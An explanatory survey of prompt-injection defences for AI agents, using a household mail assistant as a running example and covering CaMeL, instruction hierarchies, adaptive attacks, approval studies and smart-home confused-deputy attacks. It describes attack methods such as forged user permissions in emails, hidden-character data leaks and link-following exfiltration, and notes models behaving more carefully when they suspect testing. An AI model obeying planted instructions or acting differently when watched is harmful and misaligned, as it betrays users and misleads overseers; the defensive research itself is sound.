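Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most task failures under CaMeL occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before it saw the data. AgentDojo probably understates this problem because, by Costa and colleagues' classification, only about a fifth of its tasks require the agent to read something before it can choose its next action. *AgentDyn* (2026) used 60 tasks that all require such reading and that include helpful instructions from third parties. It reports severe drops in completed tasks for CaMeL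 and other designs that depend on an initial plan.

"Deal with my mail" is a request of this kind. CaMeL's privileged model would have to write a branch for every sort of message that might arrive. The stranger couldn't add a branch but could select one, and might trigger the one that shares the feed with the owner's sister. FIDES's yes-or-no questions and PRUDENTIA's endorsements make more of these tasks possible, but only by letting outside text have some influence.

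### When the labels are right and the action is wrong

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to make the payment described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels cannot distinguish the genuine bill from the false one, since both come from the same untrusted file. Without endorsement, Randori blocks both payments. Endorsement lets it pay the genuine bill, but the labels then no longer stop it from paying the false one. The CaMeL paper also excludes this case from what its system defends against.

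A summary has a similar weakness. Costa and colleagues point out that an email can tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary, so the household's owner might miss an important message. One defence is to require trusted values in the most important fields, or to check those fields against a trusted record, as a typed release does. That works for a payee the user has paid before, but there is no trusted record to check a summary against.

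### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels accumulate unless something removes them, so in a long-running system more and more data is labelled untrusted or secret. Gregory, Domico and colleagues call this *label creep* in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). They simulated systems with different numbers and arrangements of agents, and found that good design reduces the resulting loss of usefulness but cannot fully prevent it.

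*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. In a test with a small model, this removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. Almost all the attacks kept their labels. The tradeoff may be sensible for many uses, but it gives up the certainty that made labels attractive.

Comparing text is also difficult. *AGATE* (2026) reports problems with content-based checks when an agent rewrites a value or reuses outside text for a legitimate purpose.

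### Tools need clear meanings

All these checks require someone to describe what each tool does with each value. Santos-Grueiro's policies covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, 85 of them protected. The first audit found 18 mistakes, nine of them serious, such as approvals expressed in ordinary language. CaMeL also needs the format of every tool's results in advance, because its program has to handle data that the privileged model hasn't received. Willison is enthusiastic about CaMeL but nervous about any design that relies on users to think about security policies.

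*APPA* (2026) allows some tools to be unlabeled, but its guarantee then covers only the labels that somebody has established. A policy can check the camera and recipient in a command to share a feed, but a click on a screen has only a position to check. The hub may also offer commands whose effects are hidden. If "run evening routine" opens the door camera, a policy on sharing the feed will not apply to it.

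## Training models to resist planted instructions

A language model given the household's setup could infer that "run evening routine" opens the door camera, even if no policy mentioned it. Researchers at AI laboratories therefore focus much of their effort on improving the deputy itself, hoping to train models that understand their task and principals well enough to disregard a stranger's instructions.

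### The case for teaching the deputy

A model that reads the night's mail has much more information than Hardy's compiler, which had only a file name. It has the owner's request, and it can recognize that a summary doesn't require a camera or that an unknown sender is asking for something only the owner should decide. It can also distinguish between items that have the same label. In the banking tests, for example, the genuine bill and the false one had the same label, but a model might detect that the payee or the amount was unusual.

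This kind of judgement doesn't depend on a gateway either. Unlike a monitor, a trained model applies what it has learned to every tool it uses, even when it only clicks on a screen. If training worked perfectly, the number of ways an agent could act would hardly matter.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides some evidence that models can learn to resist planted instructions. OpenAI trains its models on concrete challenges, including planted instructions, and aims for judgement that carries over to new situations. In one test, which OpenAI had repeatedly revised to provoke failures, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board whose messages encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and its successor GPT-6 Astra in none. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions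 and complicated permissions, unauthorized or harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra. Such mistakes can happen without any text from a stranger, so tracking provenance wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

### How the defences work

An *instruction hierarchy* ranks the sources of text a model reads. Instructions from the system's makers and developers come first, then the user's. Third-party text, such as an email, has no authority to redirect the agent beyond what the user asked for. Training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked source when two sources conflict. The ranking resembles the integrity labels CaMeL uses, but no software outside the model enforces it.

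*Adversarial training* exposes the model to attacks and rewards it for resisting them. Developers can prepare the attacks in advance, as they did for the research systems StruQ and Meta SecAlign. OpenAI instead uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The model learns to resist GPT-Red's attacks while still completing legitimate tasks.

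Marking changes the model's input without changing the model itself. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model to concentrate on the trusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on the request.

A *detector* is a separate program, usually a small language model, that classifies text as safe or unsafe before the main model reads it or after it responds. Two designs are more elaborate. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time, with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If both runs produce the same tool call, the text, not the user's request, probably caused it.

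### What happened when attackers adapted

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published a test of 12 such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested only against fixed lists of known attacks or generic automated ones. The researchers argue that a defence should be tested against attackers who know how it works and change their methods to beat it.

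Their attacks share a loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it works, selects the best versions and uses them to improve the next proposals. They ran this loop in four ways:

- **Gradients:** The attacker uses the model's internal calculations to find changes in wording that make success more likely.
- **Reinforcement learning:** Another language model writes the attacks, and training adjusts that model according to their scores.
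- **Search:** A language model rewrites the most promising attacks over many generations.
- **People:** More than 500 participants in an online contest wrote attacks by hand.

Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded far more often. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its maker's rules.

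| Defence | Type | Adaptive attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marking | search | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeated request | search | above 95% |
| RPO | optimized instructions | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | training | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | training | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | training | search | 96% |
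| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | detectors | search | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | detector | search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | secret word | reinforcement learning | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | second run | search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

Gradient-based attacks also succeeded against RPO in 96% of cases. On a selection of scenarios, the search method succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest's participants together found a successful attack for every scenario.

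Many successful attacks presented the attacker's goal as a routine step in the user's task, so reminding the model of that task, as Prompt Sandwiching does, helped little. These attacks were also hard to detect because their text looked like ordinary office procedure, and a stricter detector would have blocked more harmless messages.

These attackers had plenty of computing power and many attempts, and the search method received the detectors' confidence scores. The stranger who emails the household assistant may lack these advantages. But Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a few days of rented computing can break it. They also warn against using the rates to rank the defences, because the tests differed. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

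The results are stronger evidence against training on attacks prepared in advance than against training in general. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training has produced meaningful robustness only when it generated new attacks along the way, and only against that type of attack. Training with GPT-Red comes closer to this method than StruQ or Meta SecAlign did.

### How often attacks succeed in 2026

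*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) recounts early studies of chatbots in which attacks succeeded 50 to 80% of the time and larger models seemed, if anything, more vulnerable. The laboratories' recent figures are much lower. The figures for Claude Opus 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as reported in The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), and the figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from Digital Applied (2026). Gray Swan is a security firm that runs contests in which people attack AI agents.

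| Model | Setting | Attacker | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | GPT-Red | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan: coding, tools, computer use | fixed set of 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan: coding, tools, computer use | fixed set of 1,130 attacks | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | the same | the same | 15 | 2.0% |
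| Claude Fable 5 (June) | coding | adaptive | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

OpenAI's own figure for Astra is probably more flattering than the one based on Gray Swan's attacks, because OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train the model and to test it. Outside contestants wrote Gray Swan's attacks, but they did so months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted the attacks to it.

The two Gray Swan results are not directly comparable either. Planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested on both sets, in 20.0% of cases on the smaller set and 27.0% on the larger one. The larger set was apparently harder, but not by enough to explain the whole gap between Opus 5 and Astra.

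Detectors can lower the rates further. When Opus 5 controlled a browser without extra protection, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. Anthropic's Auto Mode adds one check that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and another that reviews risky actions before they happen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with both checks in place. This is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% per scenario.

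Newer models aren't automatically safer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding of "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in its November models, which led the company to adjust when the models refuse high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the attack success rates measured in tests will understate the danger from real mail.

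### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every try fails.

| Success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 18.1% | 86.5% | 347 |
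| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | 69 |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | nearly 100% | 14 |

It therefore matters whether a published attack success rate is measured per attempt or per scenario. If each attempt has a 0.41% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. But if attacks succeeded in only 0.41% of scenarios after 200 attempts at each, that would be an excellent result.

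Real attack attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for a model from November 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded in 33.6% of cases with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. The formula, which assumes independence, predicts 38% for ten attempts, fairly close to the actual result, but 99% for a hundred, far above it.

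The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an attack works half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest, its average success rate is 5%, and the formula predicts 40% after ten tries. The real figure is 10%, and more tries won't raise it because the attack always fails in the other nine scenarios. Whenever the chance of success differs between scenarios but stays constant within each one, applying the formula to the average overstates the overall rate.

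Whether attacks succeed independently matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which targets are compromised. If a stranger sends one email to 10,000 households and the average success rate is 0.2%, the expected number of successes is 20, whether or not the outcomes are related.

An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula for independent attempts predicts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had not authorized it to send anything, but ordinary emails got it to send a message in 0.67% of cases. An attacking model then read the assistant's setup instructions and revised its emails after each failure, with up to 45 attempts per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with the 26% expected from 45 independent attempts at the original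 rate.

The attacking model's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases, so much of the gain came from knowing the target and choosing a better approach rather than from persistence.

### When the attacker supplies a false context

Most of the successful emails contained a forged earlier message from the user giving permission, rather than an open instruction to ignore the user. The assistant treated the forgery as genuine. The best emails also worked on models they hadn't been written for, succeeding in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

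Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that the usual aim of separating instructions from data is too narrow. They draw on *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions that permit it. They judge an agent's actions by the same five factors. An attacker can falsify any of them, for example by lying about who made a request or whether somebody approved it. A travel refund may be legitimate if the department head approved it, but an agent that ignores every claim of approval in an email will also refuse genuine refunds.

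Their impossibility argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has produced the same appearance, and nothing the agent can verify contradicts it. Let *q* be the probability that the agent acts on what it observes. It must be the same in both situations:

- The agent refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *q*.
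- The agent carries out the attack with probability *q*.

When planted instructions look the same to an agent as genuine requests, the share of attacks it falls for and the share of genuine requests it refuses always add up to 100%. An agent that falls for only 1% of these attacks must therefore refuse 99% of the genuine requests, and training cannot change this.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't support the "always" in the paper's title. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't establish whether such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. An agent can tell the two situations apart by checking a signed message or a company's records, or by asking the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible but still a prediction.

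Their other experiments tested existing defences on these cases. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which claimed that the assistant had some authority to act in one email and made a neutral remark in the other. Two versions of the Prompt Guard detector did little better than chance at telling them apart, and one did worse. The detectors saw only the email and not the user's request, so the results reflect a limit of filtering emails without that context more than a fault in the detectors.

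The results for Meta SecAlign cast more doubt on training. When the user had authorized only reading, the model replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the model it was built from. It also replied to neutral emails more often. When both models had to report suspicious content, Meta SecAlign flagged 54.6% of planted instructions, while the original model flagged 89.8%. Training against one style of attack appears to have weakened other judgements that an assistant needs.

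Some results favour the laboratories' view. They show that better information about the principal's wishes helps, at least when nobody is forging it. When an email contained one request the user had authorized and one the user had not, GPT-5.4 sent the unauthorized message in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. A plain statement that outside messages needed approval reduced both figures to zero. Models also carried out fewer requests outside their remit after seeing several examples of legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance with such requests fell from 29.9% to 7.0%, although GPT-5.4 still complied with 24.5%.

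A model that ignored every command in outside text could still act on false data in it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that such data could cause unintended clicks in browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, and let attackers run their own code through programming agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

A review of a more recent system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, shows the same pattern. It notes better resistance to indirect injection, but describes Mythos 5.1's acceptance of unverifiable claims of authorization as a relative weakness.

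### The stranger, the lodger and the sister

If the household assistant ran on one of these models, the stranger's original email would probably fail. Its request for the door camera's feed has nothing to do with the assistant's task of summarising mail, and current training covers such obvious mismatches well. The assistant wouldn't need a rule about the camera or the hub to refuse.

When the lodger makes a request, he is the user, so a rule against obeying outside text doesn't apply to him. If the developer has instructed the assistant not to show him the camera, the hierarchy ranks that instruction above his request. In OpenAI's tests, Astra followed higher-ranked instructions of this kind 99.99% of the time. But this protection works only if his login identifies him to the assistant as the lodger.

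The instruction "Deal with my mail" gives a patient attacker more opportunity. The stranger could write as the owner's sister, explain that she has a new address, and include a forged note in which the owner agrees to share the camera. The sister might one day send a genuine message with the same content, and an assistant that has only the text must treat both alike. To tell them apart, it needs something the stranger can't write into an email, such as an address already in the owner's contacts or an answer from the owner.

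## Limiting what a misled model can do

A designer can also assume that some email will eventually fool the assistant, and decide in advance how much harm that could cause. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends this assumption. David C, its technical director for platforms research, bases the advice on a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack that programmers learned to prevent.

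### Why SQL injection had a cure

SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever name a visitor types into a query:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Ann'
```

A visitor who types `x' OR 'a' = 'a` instead of a name changes what the query means. The condition is now true for every order, so the database returns them all. The cure is a parameterised query:

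```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
```

The database determines the structure of this query separately from the visitor's text and treats that text only as a name to look for, so nothing the visitor types can become an instruction.

A language model has no equivalent of the question mark that marks the place for data in a database query. The owner's request and the stranger's email reach it as one sequence of tokens, or pieces of text, and it predicts the next token from all of them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker can do whatever the model's tools allow. If they can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

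### Does the conclusion follow?

Without the boundary, nothing in a model's design guarantees that it will ignore the stranger, but it may still do so. People have no such built-in boundary either, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker. Customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so the employer's software limits the refunds the worker can give. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist such deception better than a person would. Even so, Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

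Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data wouldn't be enough. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund example, the claim of approval is data, and a parameterised query would store it whether or not it was true. An agent would still have to act on information it can't verify, so David C's conclusion holds up better than his argument for it.

The conclusion is also about the model, not the whole system. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system may be secure even if its model is vulnerable. David C's main advice is similarly to constrain the model's actions with ordinary software. Tymshare didn't fix its compiler by improving the compiler's judgement either, so classical deputies and language models differ less than "inherently confusable" suggests.

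### Lowering the model's privileges to the writer's

One rule that David C recommends comes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. If an agent *A* has read text from parties *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, then:

Allowed = Priv(*A*) ∩ Priv(*T*₁) ∩ … ∩ Priv(*T*ₙ)

This resembles IPC Inspection on phones, but it lacks the exception for replies, which let the stranger's email through. It blocks the stranger, who has no rights over the camera. It also blocks the lodger, who may not view the feed and whose request counts as text the assistant has read. If the assistant has read only a message from the owner's sister, it may show her the camera feed, provided she has permission to view it and really sent the message.

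Under this rule, the assistant can do almost nothing after one message from a stranger. Read strictly, the rule even stops it from fetching the next message, because the stranger has no right to read the owner's mail, so ordinary software would have to give each message to a fresh copy of the model. The owner could still get her summaries, but she couldn't ask the assistant to offer a plumber some free times from her calendar, because the plumber has no right to see the calendar. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

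### Removing one of three abilities

Willison's better-known, less drastic rule is to never give an agent all three of the abilities that together let an attacker steal data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) lists them as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If the agent lacks any one of them, the theft fails, however persuasive the email is. No gateway has to judge the request, because the agent can't carry it out.

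The household assistant has all three. Taking away the mail or the camera would defeat its purpose, so the obvious choice is to stop it from sending anything out. Willison (2026) considers this the easiest ability to restrict without making an agent much less useful. The owner would then have to share the feed with her sister herself.

It's hard to find every way an agent can leak data, though, because even loading an image or opening a link can send data out. Willison describes a flaw that Ayush Paul found in Claude's web tool. The tool blocked addresses the model had made up but followed links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link after another. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

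The trifecta also covers only the theft of data. A stranger who wants the assistant to unlock the front door doesn't need it to send anything out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this with a broader set of properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

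An agent may have at most two of these in a session, unless a person approves its actions or there is another reliable check. The owner could choose among three versions of her assistant:

| Properties kept | Restriction | What she can no longer ask for |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | it reads mail only from people she trusts | a summary of all the night's mail |
| A and C | it has no access to her mailbox, camera or locks | anything that involves them |
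| A and B | it sends only to trusted people, or after she approves, and changes nothing without her approval | replies to strangers while she is asleep |

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison praised the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, since an agent without private data can still do damage. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can't reach anything that matters. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection only if somebody correctly decides which systems are sensitive. A door lock is obviously sensitive, but people might overlook a lamp, which someone could use to tell whether the house is empty.

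Meta also lets an agent switch properties during a session if the switch breaks the attack. For example, the assistant could browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening her private files.

### Separating text from powers

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that let an agent keep its powers but stop untrusted text from triggering any action with harmful side effects. In the strictest, the *action-selector*, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. Two others, *dual LLM* and *code-then-execute*, are the basis of CaMeL. Another, *context minimisation*, removes the user's own words before the model writes its answer, in case they contain an attack.

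The remaining two divide the work like this:

| Pattern | Component | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | planner | the user's request | fix the list of actions |
| | model during execution | outside text | supply the details those actions need |
| Map-reduce | a separate model for each item | one outside item | return an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no |
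| | model or program that combines the answers | only those answers | use tools |

In *plan-then-execute*, the planner fixes the agent's actions in advance. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to his boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A planted calendar entry can change the email's contents, but it can't add a third action or change the recipient.

*Map-reduce* also limits how untrusted text can affect the agent. If the task is to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, a model reads each file separately and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly included, but it can't cause the agent to send other files.

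In the household example, plan-then-execute prevents the assistant from using the camera when asked to summarize mail, as CaMeL does. Under map-reduce, the owner could have the assistant answer her sister automatically. A model would check whether each message contains a question about who is at the door, and if so, the assistant would send the camera feed to the sister's saved address. With either pattern, the owner would have to give up open-ended requests like "deal with my mail".

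### The cost in usefulness

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this cost is small for an email assistant, because outside text should very rarely determine which actions it takes. That seems right for summaries and holiday notices. But an agent built this way also ignores genuine approvals, and people presumably want an assistant partly to respond to whatever arrives.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, shows what users give up when outbound access is restricted. It limits outbound requests with fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that users also lose agent mode and deep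 research. OpenAI says most people don't need the setting, and warns that data could still leak through connected apps. Willison may be right that outbound access is the least harmful ability to remove, but users of Lockdown Mode still lose most of what the agent can do.

### Harm within the permitted powers

Restricting a model's actions doesn't prevent misuse of the actions still allowed. If the owner lets her assistant answer questions from couriers, a burglar can pose as a courier and ask when nobody will be home, and the restrictions won't block the reply.

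Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a version that is harder to notice. A user asks an assistant to reply to an attacker's email, and hidden text in that email gets the assistant to look up confidential information and encode it in the reply in invisible characters. Allowing the assistant to message only the user's coworkers would stop this leak, but an attacker could still get it to ask a coworker to approve something dangerous.

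Limits can apply to the content and size of an action as well as its type. ChatGPT has a check called Safe Url, designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The check then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Like a cap on refunds, this reduces the loss without requiring the model to recognise the deception. It wouldn't help much if the user confirmed the transfer without reading the information.

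### Do people read what they approve?

Several of these rules rely on a person to approve actions they would otherwise block, but measurements suggest that this is a weak safeguard. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

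Auto Mode's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 that the testers approved and missed only six that they caught, so requiring both to approve a command would have added almost nothing. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers weren't risking their own work. Willison is convinced that the check beats constant human approval, but he notes that 11% of the commands still got through. He also wants independent evidence about planted instructions, since installing a malicious software package could look like a routine step in setting up a project.

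People did better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the task.

| How permissions worked | Average number of questions | Excess actions blocked |
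|---|---|---|
| Participant approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participant set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, the model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Blocking everything it referred would have stopped all seven, but also three actions that the task required. In the third group, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they saw.

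Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, and the study involved no attacker. Still, the results suggest that people judge better when they make a few decisions in plain language than when they read technical commands all day. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it shows them, although they may reject them for being bad rather than dangerous.

Asking for approval less often may therefore help, as long as each question is accurate. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes tying approval to an action's actual effect instead of the agent's description of it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) would also show what the action leads to when combined with earlier steps. In the household, the question would have to name the camera and the address that would actually receive its pictures. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that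 actions are much harder to review by voice than on a screen. An owner listening to a smart speaker might not notice that her sister's address was off by one letter.

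## Smart homes without a single gateway

A question on the assistant's screen protects the door camera only from commands that the assistant sends. Commands can also reach the camera by other routes, and the owner would never see a question about those. If confused deputies are harder to prevent without a single gateway, evidence of this should appear in smart homes.

### Six routes to one camera

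Suppose the household's camera takes commands from its own app and from the hub. The owner has also set up automation rules, a voice assistant, and a second company's light switch that connects to the hub. There are then at least six ways to switch the camera off. The table shows which components receive the command on each route.

| Route | Camera maker's cloud | Hub | Another company's cloud | Camera |
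|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's app, at home | no | no | no | yes |
| Camera's app, away from home | yes | no | no | yes |
| Hub's app | no | yes | no | yes |
| Automation rule | no | yes | no | yes |
| Light-switch company's cloud | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Voice assistant | no | yes | yes | yes |

The hub receives four of the six commands and the camera maker's cloud receives one. The camera is the only place where complete mediation is possible, because it alone receives all six. But four of them come from the hub, and the camera cannot tell whether the owner, a rule or another company's software prompted each one. EnTrust faced the same difficulty on phones.

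### What SmartThings checked

Some smart-home platforms have been much more centralised than this. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined Samsung's SmartThings, which ran other developers' apps in its own cloud. The apps could send commands to devices through a hub in the home and receive *events*, messages that report a change, such as smoke in the kitchen.

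The researchers obtained the source code of 499 apps, nearly all of those in the store, and of 132 device handlers, the programs that represent physical devices in the cloud. They compared the permissions each app had with those it used. In 55% of the apps, a permission covered more than the app needed. For example, an app that only locked the door automatically could also unlock it. In 43%, the app had entire permissions it never used, because approving an app for one function of a device gave it access to all of them. An app that asked to read a lock's battery level could also open the lock and set new entry codes.

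Developers often could not avoid this. By then, 68 apps were using permissions they had never requested, so a stricter platform would have broken them.

Fernandes and colleagues then built four attacks:

| Result | Method | Program misused |
|---|---|---|
| A siren sounds for no reason | an app without permissions forges a carbon monoxide warning | an alarm app |
| An empty house stops looking occupied | an app without permissions forges a change to the home's "mode" | a vacation app that switches lights on and off |
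| The door lock accepts a burglar's code | the attacker steals a login token and sends a command that the app's screen doesn't offer | an app for locking and unlocking doors |
| The owner's entry codes leak by text message | a battery monitor reads the lock's events | none |

The siren and vacation attacks are clear cases of a confused deputy. The vacation attack took one line of code. In the siren attack, the owner had allowed the alarm app to sound the siren, and the attacking app could set it off only by sending the alarm app a forged warning. SmartThings delivered the warning as if the detector had sent it, and gave the alarm app no way to verify its source.

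Three of the four attacks require the owner to install a hostile app, and owners may not be hard to persuade. In a survey of 22 SmartThings users, 17 were interested in the battery monitor and 20 would have let it monitor their door lock. Only three realised that it could send their entry codes to somebody else. The participants were home automation enthusiasts, so other people probably would not have been more suspicious.

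SmartThings' own cloud ran the apps and delivered the events, so a missing gateway cannot explain these results. SmartThings lacked a reliable record of who had sent each event, much as Tymshare's operating system lacked a record of who had chosen the file. Fernandes and colleagues point out that Android enforces the identities of apps that message each other, so the receiving app can check the sender. They recommend a similar identity for smart-home apps and rules on who may raise which events. A centralised platform could at least make both changes in one place. SmartThings replied in January 2016 that it would strengthen its login tokens by April and consider the other attacks in later releases.

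### How another company's cloud can turn off the camera

SmartThings has since become less centralised. *Towards Practical Integrity in the Smart Home with HomeEndorser* (Kafle, Jagtap and colleagues, 2021) reports that in SmartThings' later design, and in Google's, outside services generally run in their own companies' clouds and send requests over the internet. The owner approves a company once, which gives the company's cloud a token for her home. The platform can check the token, but it cannot inspect the software that uses it. A request looks the same to the platform whether the owner pressed a button, a bug in the company's software triggered it, or a thief sent it using the token.

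To limit this access, Google announced in 2019 that it would close its "Works with Nest" programme and admit only vetted partners to the replacement. After users and developers protested, it eventually offered a more flexible programme that was open to more companies. Kafle and colleagues doubt that vetting is enough, because a platform has only a limited view of software in someone else's cloud.

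The danger extends to devices that the outside company has no permission to control. Kafle and colleagues describe a burglar who wants to turn off a security camera:

1. The owner sets a rule that turns the camera on when she leaves and off when she returns.
2. The platform stores a shared value, "home" or "away", that several services may change. One of them is Kasa, a service for controlling a light switch.
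3. The burglar steals Kasa's token, which gives no access to the camera, and changes the value to "home".
4. The platform checks whether Kasa may change the value, and it may.
5. The rule takes effect, and the platform turns off the camera.

Earlier researchers had shown that an attack of this kind works on a Nest camera.

Capabilities wouldn't stop this attack, because the automation rule already has permission to control the camera. The burglar only supplies the value that triggers the rule, as the attacker supplies the flag in the 2016 proof. Provenance labels could stop the attack by marking values from outside services as untrusted. But these services exist partly to report whether anyone is home, and 19 of 33 Nest services in an earlier dataset would have lost that function under such a policy.

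HomeEndorser, Kafle and colleagues' system, compares the claim with what has recently happened in the house. One possible policy allows a change from "away" to "home" only if someone has just unlocked the front door with the correct code. The system checks for recent changes instead of current readings because many sensors reset soon after an event. It uses only readings that outside services cannot alter. If nothing supports the claim, HomeEndorser blocks the change and notifies the owner.

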